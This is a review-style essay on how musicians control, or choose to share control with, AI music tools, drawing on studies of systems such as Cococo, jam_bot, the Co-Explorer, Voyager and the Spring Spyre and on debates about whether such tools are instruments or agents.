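Cococo did reliably better on 13 of the 15 measures, including trust, learning and the sense of collaborating. The exceptions were effort and uniqueness.

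Many participants built their pieces one voice at a time, which made mistakes easier to trace. The sliders fell short when people wanted to control a quality that had no slider. Some set the surprise slider to "conventional" hoping for slower, calmer music, and to "surprising" for shorter notes. This worked only some of the time, because the slider affects how predictable the notes are, not how many there are. When it failed, some wrote a few notes of the kind they wanted and hoped the model would continue in the same way.

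The ratings are good evidence that novices felt more in control, but they cover all the tools together, so it is unclear how much the sliders contributed. No one else listened to the pieces. Cococo's user sets the controls, presses a button and reviews the result, so it is not a live instrument.

A later study, *Novice Users' Evaluation of Two Multi-track Music Machines for AI-Assisted Music Composition* (2026), had 98 novices evaluate two composition systems, MMM-Cubase v2 and Calliope, and reported that both were easy to control. Because the study compared complete systems, it can't isolate the effect of their controls as well as the Cococo experiment did.

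### Limits and alternatives

A Voice Lane strictly limits the model to changing the voices the user has marked. Calliphony limits pitch just as strictly by preventing its model, Notochord, from choosing notes outside the performer's chosen scale, such as a pentatonic one. Calliphony can also rule out the note just played, because Notochord tends to repeat notes when the brush moves fast.

*MusicWeaver* (2025) applies such limits to longer pieces, so that an edit to one part leaves the rest unchanged. Twenty people with experience listening to, producing or researching music tested it across 30 revision tasks and preferred it to other systems for making controlled changes.

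Limits guarantee which parts of a piece a model will leave unchanged, but the part it may change can still turn out badly. One Cococo user asked for several versions of an alto line and heard dissonance in all of them. The user suspected that the existing soprano and bass left no good notes for the alto. A narrow limit can create a problem that the person can solve only by changing the parts the model had to leave unchanged.

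Choosing among alternatives requires no skill with controls, but the person can only accept or reject what the model produces. In *Expressive Communication*, Louie, Engel and Huang (2021) tested how much steering adds to choosing. They asked 26 people to compose 15 seconds of piano music that matched a picture and three keywords. With the "radio" interface, participants chose from batches of ten random phrases. With the steering interface, they chose each five-second part separately and could filter the options, for example for lower pitch or faster tempo.

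In both interfaces, the person picks from what the model offers. But someone who liked the opening of a phrase from the radio interface and disliked its ending had to reject the whole phrase, while the steering interface let them keep the opening. The program had 100 beginnings, 100 continuations of each, and 100 endings for each of those, so a person could reach a suitable phrase among a million in three choices.

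Participants rated their control at 5.0 out of 7 with steering and 2.6 with the radio. They rated their ownership at 4.8 with steering and 2.4 with the radio. The music differed less. Twenty listeners compared each participant's two pieces on a scale from −2 to 2, and favoured the steered one by an average of 0.31 for matching the picture. The participants saw no reliable difference in how well their two pieces expressed the picture.

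Steering helped with fear and conflict, which the model rarely expressed unprompted. For sadness and curiosity, choosing from random phrases worked just as well. When a model already tends towards what a person wants, choosing may be enough to get a good result, though the person feels much less that they made it.

### Playing as control, and agreed cues

Implicit control suits live performance because the system responds to the music, which leaves the performer's hands free. A performer can't compare ten alternatives in the middle of a piece, but an accompaniment system can follow a key change, for instance. In *ReaLJam* (2025), musicians with extensive piano and improvisation experience played live with a model that supplied chords. They enjoyed it, but their experience depended strongly on the interface settings, and different musicians preferred different settings. Even a system that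 responds to the music may therefore need some explicit controls.

The weakness of implicit control is ambiguity. A pianist who plays a note outside the key may be changing key, adding colour or making a mistake, but the model receives the same note in each case. Kim and colleagues argue that current systems tend to break down when players stretch the tempo or make mistakes, partly because most systems assume a fixed tempo. Only 12 percent of the surveyed systems emphasise handling errors.

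An agreed cue reduces the ambiguity by giving one action a fixed meaning. *The jam_bot, a Real-Time System for Collaborative Free Improvisation* (Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed over a year with Jordan Rudess, the keyboardist of the metal band Dream Theater. The model learned from recordings of his playing. On stage, Rudess needed a reliable way to shape what it generated and to settle who was leading. When he pressed a root note (the note on which a chord is built) at the very bottom of the keyboard, the model responded with a new version of the melody he had just played.

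This cue lets Rudess give an instruction without taking his hands off the keys. But it also reserves part of the keyboard for instructions, and he might want to play a low note simply as part of the music. A performer has to remember every cue under pressure, so a system can't have many.

The machine can also give cues to the person. Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba with four arms, bobs its head to the beat. It turns its head towards the marimba before leading a phrase and towards the human musician when it is their turn. These cues give the musician time to prepare, but they don't let the musician change what Shimon will do.

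### How much the system may do alone

Autonomy settings control how much a system does without being asked. Rudess could switch jam_bot between supplying chords, playing the lead melody and trading phrases with him. At the end of his first concert with jam_bot, in September 2024, he left the stage and let the model keep playing alone. MIT Media Lab (2026) announced that at two concerts in October 2026, jam_bot would create music in real time for a chamber choir to sing, so the singers would have to follow the model.

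Such modes make a system more predictable by limiting what can happen. In *Enhancing Expressive Musical Conversation in the jam_bot*, Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues (2026) concede that the original modes restricted the tempo, the form or the players' roles. They retrained the model so that it can trade phrases freely at varying tempos.

Channel-AI, an assistant for mixing live sound, has five levels of automation. At every level it acts only when the engineer asks, and the engineer can edit or undo each setting it suggests. Its designers chose this approach after sound engineers told them they feared losing creative control and, in some cases, their jobs. The design addresses the fear of losing control fairly directly, but the engineer needs time to check the suggestions and may not have it when a microphone starts to feed back in the middle of a song.

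### Seeing what comes next, and stopping it

According to *A model of virtuosity* (Taylor, 2024), Rudess also wanted to know what jam_bot was about to do, so the developers gave him a screen showing the model's upcoming notes. If he didn't like them, he could make the model start again or use a "kill switch" to take over.

Because jam_bot writes its notes before playing them, it can show the performer a preview. A longer preview gives the performer more time to object, but working further ahead makes the notes more likely to be out of date, as with Magenta RealTime 3. Reading a screen also takes attention away from the keyboard and the other musicians.

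Restarting discards notes before anyone hears them, whereas a kill switch usually cuts off music the audience is already hearing. Calliphony has a gentler kill switch that stops the music whenever the calligrapher holds the brush still. In the interface for *Live Music Models*, users can clear the music's history, which helps when an old style lingers after the prompts have changed.

A stop control can keep a bad passage from getting worse if the performer notices the problem in time, but it can't produce a good one. Rudess told the audience that playing with jam_bot was fun but "really, really challenging". He performed successfully with all these methods at once, but no one tested a concert without the preview or the switch. He is a virtuoso who helped to develop the system, so a less experienced player might find so many controls overwhelming.

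### Words or handles?

Jam_bot's lead developer contrasted it with Suno and Udio, which generate songs from text and, in his view, "lack controllability". According to *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025), users of these services type a description into a text box and can add suggested style tags or their own lyrics. They can also ask for a track without vocals.

Words are well suited to all of these. A person can use them to say whether a song should have vocals and to supply lyrics, which no slider could specify. Words are much worse for specifying amounts. "More melancholy" leaves open how much more, and a request for a gradual build-up leaves its exact shape to the model. With a fader, the person controls the amount and timing of each change.

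Two recent experiments directly compared words with sliders, though for writing text instead of music. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. "Funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" a counter, and "add a table" a switch. Twelve people used both this program and ordinary prompting to reproduce target texts. Each text had four required properties, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. Raters who didn't know which interface had produced a text found 3.61 of the four properties on average with the new controls and 3.31 with ordinary prompting.

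That is a small gain, but participants' sense of control rose from 4.1 to 6.3 out of 7. As in the 2021 piano experiment, the interface seems to have changed how people felt more than what they made. The new program also highlighted the words each control had affected and kept a map of earlier versions, so the ratings don't reflect the sliders alone.

Eleven of the 12 participants had trouble expressing degree in words. One who had asked for a shorter text complained, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%." Sliders made up 52 percent of the controls people created but 86 percent of the adjustments they made. People tended to set switches and menus only once. But a number on a slider means little until the user has heard or read the result. For complex qualities such as "professional", one participant had to try the maximum first to find out what the slider could do. Eight participants preferred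 plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks.

To steer a model with words, people also need to know what they want to change. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) had a language model write 30 versions of a text and looked for the directions in which the model's internal values varied most, much as GANSpace does for images. A second model gave these directions names such as "Formality" or "Urgency", and each became a slider. All 16 participants said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One wanted a storm description to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't think how to ask for that, and liked a slider called "Dissonance".

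With sliders, participants spent 3.2 minutes per text, compared with 5.7 without them, and their median effort rating fell from 6 to 2 out of 7. They felt equally successful either way. The sliders may have reduced time and effort partly by giving participants less to consider, since each task offered at most three ready-made sliders and participants were told to rely on them instead of typing. The sliders also had side effects, and participants disagreed about whether each one changed only what it was named for. Thirteen participants used a display that marked changes in the text, which helped them catch these effects.

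Each adjustment took about 15 seconds to appear, so these sliders don't provide continuous control. They save the user from having to find the right words, but a musician would also need a faster response. The interface for *Live Music Models* partly addresses both needs by suggesting prompts and letting users adjust their strength while the music plays. Another slider sets how unpredictable the music is.

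## Do creative users want more control or more surprise?

Musicians sometimes want less control, and the interface for *Live Music Models* gives them a slider for unpredictability. Their preference seems to depend on whether they are looking for an idea or carrying one out, and on how easily they can discard a surprise they don't like.

Studies of this question often fail to separate influence, the feeling of control, and satisfaction. Influence is how much a person's actions change the output, which a researcher can check by varying the actions and comparing the results. The feeling of control is the person's impression of that influence. Satisfaction is how much they like the work or the way they made it. Raising one doesn't necessarily raise the others.

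### Buttons that did nothing

*Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that searches for sounds together with a sound designer. It uses reinforcement learning, meaning that it tries actions and learns from rewards which ones to prefer. The first version controlled a synthesizer with 12 hidden settings, each with a low, medium and high level. At every step, the program moved one setting up or down a level. The user clicked "+" if the sound was getting closer to something they liked and "−" if it was moving away, and the program treated the clicks as rewards.

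In a pilot study, four people with expertise in sound design tried three variants of a program that moved from sound to sound. One variant always made the move with the best record so far, another ignored the participants' clicks and moved at random, and the third did each half of the time. Only one participant noticed the random variant. The other three could not tell the variants apart, so they could not tell whether their clicks had any influence. One participant remarked that "you convince yourself that the machine helps you". All four enjoyed following the program but complained that it did not always react properly, so they could enjoy themselves without feeling fully in control.

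The participants may have missed the difference between the variants because it was tiny. Twelve settings with three levels each allow 3¹², or 531,441, different sounds. From each sound the program had 16 possible moves on average, which makes about 8.5 million moves, and it kept a separate record for each one. Three of the participants clicked about once every 2.6 seconds, and the average time with each variant was 5.9 minutes, so they clicked roughly 140 times per variant. Even the variant that used every click had very little data to learn from. Scurto and colleagues mention a related experiment in which users did tell a random program from a learning one.

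### Searching without a target

Precise control is of limited use to someone who doesn't yet know what they want. When the pilot participants explored synthesizers by hand using unlabelled knobs, some turned each knob through its whole range to learn what it did. Others moved the knobs more or less at random, and one of them found a sound they preferred to their previous one. An accident can also change the goal. For example, someone looking for a dark drone may find a metallic rattle and build the piece around that instead. The composers who used Wekinator also valued unexpected sounds.

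After the pilot, Scurto and colleagues built the Co-Explorer, which was meant to keep the surprises but give the user more ways to intervene. It controls ten settings with about 100 levels each and can make ten moves per second without waiting for the user:

1. A neural network predicts how much the user would approve of each possible move from the current sound.
2. The program usually makes the move with the highest prediction. At first, about one move in ten heads for unfamiliar sounds instead, and this share gradually falls to zero.
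3. The user can press one key to encourage the current direction and another to discourage it. The program spreads this reward over its last few moves, because people take a moment to react.
4. The network trains on the new feedback and on a store of earlier feedback, and the cycle starts again.

Unlike the table of separate records, the network can apply what it learned about one sound to similar ones. The program also gives itself a bonus for novelty:

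R⁺ = R + √(1 / (V + 0.01))

Here R is the user's reward, which is 1 or −1, and V estimates how often the program has visited sounds like this one. A sound with one previous visit earns a bonus of about 1, as much as an approving key press. After 100 visits the bonus is only 0.1, so the program gains less by staying near familiar sounds.

The user can also mark a whole region of sounds as interesting, return to an earlier sound, turn the knobs by hand, or make the program jump somewhere new. Jumping saves time because moving a single setting across its range in small steps takes ten seconds.

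Twelve professionals tried the Co-Explorer in a three-hour workshop. They first had 25 minutes to explore the available sounds before choosing five that represented the range. On average, they let the program run by itself for 13 of those minutes. The number of times they pressed a key to guide it ranged from 54 to 1,489. They then had 30 minutes to create two sounds for each of four pictures. Some people collected promising sounds by jumping around and refined them afterwards, often by hand. Others let the program explore and occasionally guided it. One person who wanted quick results had no patience for "listening to the agent wandering around", while another enjoyed going along with it more than they do in their usual work.

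Participants found the program easier to work with in the picture task. This fits the idea that surprise helps most when the goal is open, but by then they had also had an hour to get used to the program.

In a separate experiment, 14 people alternated between ordinary knobs and the Co-Explorer. They rated the Co-Explorer higher on qualities such as "inventive" and "exciting", and the knobs higher on qualities such as "clear" and "efficient". Their ratings of enjoyment did not reliably differ. The ratings show only that the Co-Explorer seemed more creative to use, although Scurto and colleagues conclude that their program supports creativity better. They did not assess the sounds people made, and participants always used the knobs first.

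Scurto's *Musicking Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes *ægo*, a performance that grew out of experiments with the Co-Explorer. In *Towards Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Visi and Tanaka apply a similar method to mappings between a player's gestures and a synthesizer. Their program proposes mappings, and the player judges each one while playing it. The player only has to recognise a mapping they like, rather than think of examples as a Wekinator user does.

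### Why performers need reliability

An audience won't wait while a performer tries again. Suppose a gesture produces the intended sound 95 times out of 100, and failures are independent. The chance that 20 such gestures all work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Someone exploring sounds at home would hardly mind that error rate and might even save some of the errors. Practice also depends on repeatability, because a player improves a movement by repeating it and comparing the results.

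Predictability can matter to songwriters too. *Amuse* (2024) tested a songwriting tool that suggests chords. One participant felt "more enriched and musical" using the tool with a music generator, but found the generator alone more intuitive "because I knew what to expect from it".

*Opening the Design Space* (Martin, 2026) recounts two years of performing with IMPSY, the platform behind Agentier. IMPSY runs a small neural network on a cheap single-board computer and exchanges MIDI messages with a synthesizer. Martin trained the main model on his own improvisations with eight continuous controls. When the player stops, the model continues the control movements, including their timing. Martin built five instruments with IMPSY and used them in 15 performances and recordings between February 2024 and January 2026.

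On the first instrument, an earlier model with a single control chose the notes and their rhythm but received no input from the player. On the later instruments, the model also received the player's input. Martin found the model more useful for changing the character of the sound than for playing notes, since it could turn five knobs at once and he could not. He also shortened the pause before the model took over to a tenth of a second, the same as in Agentier. He describes the result as something a performer can "guide and adjust, but not fully control". The short pause makes surprises frequent, but the performer can easily stop them, because touching a control immediately takes it back from the model.

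In January 2026 Martin played an improvisation festival with three groups, where the music could be anything from sparse and quiet to loud and dense. He felt able to manage this only after adding a controller with touch strips and lights that showed what the model was doing. He also gave up the cheapest computer, partly because it took 114 seconds to start playing after being switched on, compared with 38 seconds for a faster one. A long restart is embarrassing on stage if somebody trips over the power cable.

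Martin seldom retrained the model because retraining took minutes to hours. Instead, he changed which controls and sound settings it was connected to, and over time he learned how it tended to behave. The evidence is one musician's account of instruments he designed, but 15 performances and recordings gave him far more chances to find practical problems than a laboratory session would.

*Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship* also describes trust growing with practice, over five duo performances by Martin and Yichen Wang in late 2025. Martin played Agentier, and Wang played Sù, an instrument that feeds sound from RAVE back into itself. Agentier's sound tended to drift, while Sù's was hard to change. Martin therefore felt in control when his sound was stable, and Wang when hers was changing. By the fifth performance they had swapped views, although they report that the instruments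 behaved as before.

Both players had learned to recover from trouble. Wang would send a burst of noise into Sù to make it active again. Martin kept tapping his controller so that the model's recent history consisted mostly of his own input, which limited how much it could interrupt. These techniques made them more willing to let the instruments run. They considered starting from a saved preset but preferred to begin in an unpredictable state, because the risk of failure was part of what made the performance worthwhile.

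### Eight years with one instrument

*Reflections on Eight Years of Instrument Creation with Machine Learning*, by Fiebrink and Sonami, is the longest record of using an unpredictable instrument. Sonami had performed for more than 20 years with a sensor glove whose mapping she programmed by hand. She has played her own music on the Spring Spyre, her Wekinator instrument, in more than 50 performances.

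The Spring Spyre has three thin springs attached to audio pickups on a metal wheel. Software splits the signal from each spring into five frequency bands and measures the strength of each band and their total, giving 18 numbers in all. Wekinator's neural networks turn these numbers into sound settings. The springs keep vibrating after Sonami lets go, so the sound continues to change without her.

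By the time of the account, she had kept the instrument's physical design, based on springs and pickups, for three years. She rarely changed the frequency bands either. But she did retrain the models, sometimes going through hundreds before settling on a set for one piece. Martin instead kept his model and changed the equipment around it. Both players kept part of the instrument the same long enough to get to know it.

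Sonami controls the amount of surprise by choosing her training examples, which she calls adjusting the "predictability index". Suppose two examples pair different spring vibrations with pitches of 200 and 210 Hz, and the model's pitch output changes evenly between them. If the vibration wavers by a tenth of the distance between the examples, the pitch wavers by 1 Hz. With examples at 200 and 1000 Hz, the same change in vibration moves the pitch by 80 Hz. Real networks' outputs change less evenly, which adds further surprises.

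This also explains why she kept models that an engineer might reject. She had chosen springs partly because their chaotic movement would "fight" the learning process, and she often wanted the sounds the model produced as it moved from one example to another.

She still needs a way to keep a good accident. While the springs settle, she can press buttons that freeze some of the 18 numbers, which makes the effect of her gestures smaller and subtler. Freezing all of them holds the sound where it is. She can also prepare a piece closely in advance, as she did for *OCCAM IX*, composed with Eliane Radigue. At her request, Fiebrink made it easier to save models, undo changes to the training and load new models in the middle of a piece. So even a performer who seeks out surprise asked for considerable control over when it happens.

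Fiebrink writes that students often start out wanting one gesture to trigger one sound, and Sonami complains that most musicians use machine learning for precise control of music they have already composed. Both try to talk students out of these uses. Their account is good evidence that unpredictability can sustain a long artistic practice, but it doesn't show that most musicians would want it.

### What experiments on ownership measure

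Recent experiments have focused on how people feel about work they make with AI. They often measure the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results, and psychological ownership, the feeling that a work is one's own. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) points out that people may claim authorship of a text that doesn't feel like theirs.

In *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation*, Wenting He (2026) had 162 university students each compose a 30-second piece on a cyberpunk theme. With low automation, the AI suggested chords or short continuations; with medium, it generated phrases that the students could rework extensively; and with high, it generated the whole piece, and the students could make at most one small edit. Half the students had at least six years of musical training, and the others had two or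 less. All the students rated their experience from 1 to 7.

| Automation | Ownership, little training | Ownership, much training | Agency, little training | Agency, much training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 5.23 | 4.96 | 5.18 |
| Medium | 4.57 | 4.71 | 4.48 | 4.63 |
| High | 4.03 | 3.82 | 3.92 | 3.45 |

Both feelings fell as the AI did more, especially among the trained musicians. This is the strongest evidence here that automation weakens the feeling of control, because the experiment varied the automation directly and was much larger than the others. But the rule allowing only one edit made some loss of control almost certain. The experiment also did not measure whether the students liked their pieces, so we don't know from it whether they would have accepted less control for better music.

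Wenting He suggests that automation reduces effort, which reduces people's sense of ownership and, in turn, their sense of agency. The ratings fit this explanation, but the experiment did not vary effort separately, so people may instead feel ownership because they made the decisions, which also takes effort.

Krol, Llano and McCormack (2025), in *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation*, also connect ownership with effort. Their tool, Rhapsody Refiner, depends on the musician's own creative input, and participants often credited themselves with the finished song because of the work they had put into it. Krol and colleagues recommend that tools for musicians who value authorship require effort. This could backfire if the effort has no influence on the result. The pilot participants who clicked away at a random program also put in effort, and a tool could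 in principle make people feel like authors by keeping them busy with controls that do very little.

Musicians may be happy to receive surprising suggestions as long as they make the decisions. In *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (2025), participants wanted full control over the final choices but welcomed a tool that offered variations.

Giving users choices doesn't always make them feel they own the result. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, tested a program that asks users about their idea and shows its assumptions before it generates a picture, story or video. Eight people used it for 30 minutes and rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The average was 4.09 for sense of agency and 3.89 for control, but only 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. One participant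 had chosen among options at every step but felt no ownership of the result and was no longer sure it was what they had originally wanted.

Users can also be more satisfied with their control over a tool without feeling that they have more of it. *Papers-to-Posts* (2024) tested a writing tool outside the laboratory. Median satisfaction with control was 5 out of 7, compared with 3 for the baseline tool, but median perceived control was 5 for both. *Papers-to-Posts* suggests that people may not mind letting a tool take some control if they get more editing power in return.

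Ratings like these are hard to compare between people. Yichen Wang and Martin meant opposite things by "control" while playing in the same duo, and averaging their questionnaire answers would have hidden the difference. Records of what people do could help, but they also need interpreting. In the Co-Explorer workshop, a participant who pressed the guiding keys might have been steering the program or just asking for something different.

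Many of the researchers were also testing their own designs. Wang and Pushkarna recruited all eight participants from their own institution, and most worked in AI research and engineering. Participants like these may be unusually patient with an experimental tool or reluctant to disappoint its makers. Wenting He avoided this problem by using existing software, but the participants were students who received course credit and had 20 minutes to compose.

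Short sessions could make a tool seem better than it is, because its surprises are all still new, or worse, because users haven't had time to learn how to handle them. Each turn in Scurto and colleagues' comparison with ordinary knobs lasted at most five minutes. Sonami says it took her eight years to begin to understand "what the instrument wants".

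## Are these tools instruments or agents?

Laetitia Sonami calls the Spring Spyre an instrument, but she also talks about what it wants. An instrument extends its performer, while an agent makes some decisions of its own. Musicians were arguing about whether their tools were instruments or agents long before neural networks could produce sound in real time, and some now reject both terms.

### Solo or duet

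In 1993 the composer Robert Rowe proposed distinguishing instruments from agents by how a system sounds when one person plays it. If the result sounds like a solo, the system belongs to what Rowe called the instrument paradigm, in which the computer analyses the performer's gestures and uses them to guide an output that goes beyond what an ordinary instrument would produce. If the result sounds like a duet, the system belongs to the player paradigm, and its builder has tried to construct an artificial musician with its own behaviour. Rowe treated the two paradigms as ends of a continuum.

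Rowe put his own program, Cypher, near the player end. Its user draws lines on the screen to connect features of the incoming music with ways of transforming it. One connection makes Cypher answer single notes with their mirror image around the E above middle C. MIDI numbers that E as 64, so the rule is

reply = 128 − note played

An F (65) gets an E flat (63) in reply, and a G (67) gets a D flat (61). A second connection can break chords into single notes, and a third can add trills to anything loud. A loud chord then comes back one note at a time, with a trill on each.

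In this small set-up, a performer could work out every reply on paper. The system would still sound like a second musician, because its reply is a separate line that falls when the performer's line rises. Rowe also counted score followers as players, though these programs play an accompaniment in time with a soloist and the composer has chosen every note in advance. Rowe's distinction therefore describes what a listener hears, and a system that decides almost nothing can still sound like a partner.

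### Why Voyager is not an instrument

The trombonist and composer George Lewis began work on the improvising program Voyager in the mid-1980s. In *Voyager*, his notes to a recording with the saxophonist Roscoe Mitchell, Lewis (1993) writes that the program "is not an instrument, and therefore cannot be controlled by the performer".

Voyager, the program on that recording, measures the musician's volume, note lengths, register, intervals, articulation and frequency of silence. It averages these measurements over time and passes them to its music generator, where many of them shape the same features of the output. Random numbers determine much of the rest, including melody, harmony, rhythm, pacing and orchestration. They also determine whether and how the program reacts to the musician. If nobody plays, Voyager continues alone using only random numbers, with up to 12 parts and a choice of 45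 instrumental sounds for each.

A musician who wants sparse, quiet music from Voyager has no slider for it. Lewis advises working out how such music is organised and starting to play that way. The program may or may not follow the change. Lewis describes the result as two parallel streams of music, each informed by the other.

Cycling '74's *An Interview with George Lewis and Damon Holzborn, Part 1* gives more detail about a later version, which Holzborn programmed in the company's music software, Max. Each part can imitate the musician, do the opposite, or ignore them. According to Holzborn, the program chooses separately for each musical feature, so it might follow the player's rhythm while ignoring their volume. If eight features each followed, opposed or ignored the player with equal probability, at least one would follow about 96 percent of the time (1 − (2/3)⁸), so the player would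 nearly always hear some connection. All eight would follow, producing an echo, only 1 time in 6,561.

Lewis considers a system's ability to ignore the musician especially powerful. He says that if a system always waits for the musician to act, the musician feels like they are dragging a great weight around. This is a good musical reason to want an agent, but most of the live systems that Kim and colleagues surveyed still leave the initiative to the person.

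Lewis also acknowledges that much of Voyager's apparent intention comes from the listener. He compares this effect to the psychologists Heider and Simmel's film of moving triangles, in which viewers see goals and plans. An older version of Voyager played one way for three to seven seconds and then abruptly changed. After enough of these changes, he says, a listener would conclude that it was random. He and Holzborn changed this before the program appeared as piano soloist with an orchestra at Carnegie Hall. The new version checks properties of its current playing, such as volume and tempo, sets a goal, and moves towards it gradually. The goal can come from the program itself or partly from the other musicians.

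The revision made the music more coherent, but it also made the random choices harder to hear as random. A listener's impression of a mind at work is therefore poor evidence that Voyager is an agent. The design is better evidence, because the performer cannot dictate what the program plays and the program itself determines whether it responds. This won't persuade someone who thinks a random number can never amount to a decision. Lewis himself calls it a political decision to say that Voyager improvises, since he found no culturally unbiased way to separate improvising from composing.

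### What calling it a partner leaves out

A human improviser may be pleased with a good concert, or embarrassed by a bad one and not invited back by the other musicians. A trained model loses nothing if the concert goes badly. Its training may have favoured some outputs over others, but the performance doesn't matter to it as it does to the people on stage. If a partner must care how the piece turns out, none of the systems described here is a partner.

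This doesn't rule out agency in a weaker sense. A chess program chooses moves without caring whether it wins, and its opponent still has to respond to them. *Resistance, Mastery, Agency*, an article about a double bass vibrated by an electronic feedback system, distinguishes the immediate experience of agency during a performance from a biologically informed definition of the term. A musician can feel that a system is acting without believing it resembles an organism.

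The article also identifies resistance as a key feature of improvisation. Acoustic instruments often resist their players: a bow that moves too slowly or presses too hard produces a scrape, and a brass player can aim for one note and hit the one next to it. Players work around these difficulties and sometimes make music out of them, but few would consider a trumpet an agent. So a neural network that surprises its player, or seems to resist, may simply be an instrument that is difficult to play.

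That is a good answer to anyone who infers agency from surprise, but a weaker one to Lewis, because a trumpet never starts a phrase while the player is resting.

Calling these tools partners can also hide the role of the people who designed them. *Ever-shifting roles in building, composing and performing with digital musical instruments* (Tahiroğlu, 2021) describes AI-terity, a soft, folded object that a musician bends and twists to move a point through the latent space of a sound-generating network. The program keeps a running average of how much the point has been moving. If the average stays low for long enough, this counts as a sign that the musician has found an interesting sound, and the program moves the point somewhere else.

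Tahiroğlu writes that the musician takes AI-terity as an agent, an "other" with traits of its own. It may well feel that way in performance, but the builders decided that a musician should not stay in one place for too long and wrote a rule to prevent it. A musician who wanted to keep the sound disagrees with the builders, and calling the instrument restless can hide that disagreement. Davis (2018) mentions a view of musical instruments as fixed objects of "frozen agency" that do nothing until someone activates them. The phrase suits AI-terity's rule rather well, although Davis also discusses instruments with more fluid boundaries.

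### Agency as something that happens between them

Several musicians who work with neural networks think agency arises in the interaction between person and machine, rather than belonging to either one, and changes as the interaction changes. Their evidence comes mostly from detailed accounts of their own playing.

*Of altered instrumental relations* (Stefánsdóttir and Magnusson, 2025) describes how Stefánsdóttir, a violinist and composer, extended her baroque violin with sound from neural networks. She and her colleagues prepared seven sets of recordings, each typically 45 minutes to an hour long. The recordings included her own violin, a saxophonist, wind, and archive recordings of her great-grandmother speaking and singing. They used six of the sets to train RAVE models, which took an average of five days each. Training a different kind of network on the wind recordings took about ten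 minutes.

Stefánsdóttir first used RAVE to turn her violin into a guitar or a saxophone, and found this artistically uninteresting. She then tried the Living Looper, which *Living Looper* (Shepardson and Magnusson, 2023) had presented as a variation on the guitarist's loop pedal. An ordinary loop pedal records a phrase and repeats it. The Living Looper fits a small predictive model to whatever the musician plays while holding the pedal down, and uses the model to continue the music after the musician lets go. Stefánsdóttir's version has four such loops, and each learns in the context of what the others are doing.

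The loops sometimes collapsed into a hiss. A simplified example shows how this can happen. If a loop predicts that each latent number will be 0.9 times its previous value, only 12 percent of the original value remains after 20 steps and about half a percent after 50. When all the numbers are near zero, RAVE produces roughly the average sound of its training data. One hissing loop could also make the others hiss, and stopping the one she suspected did not always end the hiss.

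Stefánsdóttir calls going to the pedals at such moments a "rescue" mission. But at a concert in Reykjavík, the hiss that had disturbed her early in the improvisation later became a drone she enjoyed playing over. She hardly noticed it as a fault until she watched the video. With the saxophone model, her violin kept setting off the hiss, so she switched to playing shells and other objects. Quick, high playing had earlier produced a watery sound from the same model. A colleague traced it to a moment when the saxophonist had improvised with water in her mouth.

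Stefánsdóttir and Magnusson conclude that the system was an instrument, a co-creator and at times a composition. By their account, it led Stefánsdóttir to abandon the violin, so it clearly changed what she played. But she had deliberately avoided testing her playing techniques one by one to learn how the models responded, because she did not want to treat playing as a way to gain control. Another violinist who practised systematically might have found the system more predictable and more like an instrument.

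They also resist describing the machine as a person. They quote the musician and researcher Henrik Frisk, who points out that such talk encourages a false belief in humanlike intelligence and limits what people build. Frisk asks why a machine that can improvise should have to behave like a human.

*Distributed Agency in Collaborative Improvisation with Intelligent Instruments* (Stefánsdóttir, Ek and Magnusson, 2026) extends the approach to two musicians and several AI systems. The musicians learned the interfaces, chose recordings, trained models, rehearsed and performed, and the team then analysed how creative control was distributed among the people and machines. Stefánsdóttir and the clarinettist Robert Ek also gave a public concert with their systems in November 2025. Visit Reykjavík's *AURA II* (2025) announced it as a meeting of two musicians and systems that can be co-creators, instruments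 or compositions. With two players, it is harder to tell who did what, because one musician may respond to a phrase that the other played and a model changed.

The most pointed example is a disagreement between Wang and Martin, who perform as a duo. For *Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship*, they reviewed recordings of their five performances, wrote separate reflections, and then discussed each other's. Eight minutes into the fourth performance, the music thinned out until there was silence between the sounds. Martin took this as a sign of tight control over both instruments. Wang thought they had given some of their agency to the instruments and that she needed to regain her influence.

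They first asked when the instruments were leading and when responding, but later rejected the question and described a continuous range instead. They also named their techniques for moving along it, calling Wang's bursts of noise "injection" and Martin's constant tapping "funnelling".

Both players heard the same music and neither was obviously mistaken, so their disagreement about the fourth performance is good evidence that the feeling of control depends on more than the machine. But the disagreement doesn't show that the machine's influence on the sound depended on how they felt about it. Martin's model took over after a tenth of a second whether he experienced this as losing control or as trusting the instrument. A researcher could measure that influence by playing the same recorded gestures into the instrument with the model on and off.

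Agency can be distributed unequally, so a performer can share the work with a system and remain in charge of it. Krapovickas and Schacher (2026), in *From Control to Co-Agency*, want designers of augmented instruments to focus on responsiveness and emergent behaviour instead of the usual control and mastery. Travasso and Dorigatti (2026), in *From Passive Agent to Musical Partner*, take a similar approach with a technologically extended clarinet, but still call the creative process "distributed but performer-driven".

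### Three questions about any system

A musician can learn a lot about a system without first defining agency. They can ask whether it continues when the performer stops, whether the same action gives a dependable result, and whether the performer can override it. The table applies these questions to a gesture mapping trained in Wekinator, to Voyager, and to a live accompaniment model such as Magenta RealTime 3.

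| | Trained gesture mapping | Voyager | Live accompaniment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues when the performer stops? | No new material | Yes, it plays alone | Usually |
| Same action, dependable result? | Yes, until someone retrains it | No | In role and style, not in exact notes |
| Can the performer override it? | Yes, by moving | Only by influencing it or switching it off | Partly, and after a delay |

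A Wekinator mapping computes its output from the current sensor readings, so the sound settings stay constant while the hand is still. The Spring Spyre's springs keep vibrating after Sonami lets go, but this doesn't make it an agent, since a bell also keeps ringing after someone strikes it. An agent produces new material, as Voyager does.

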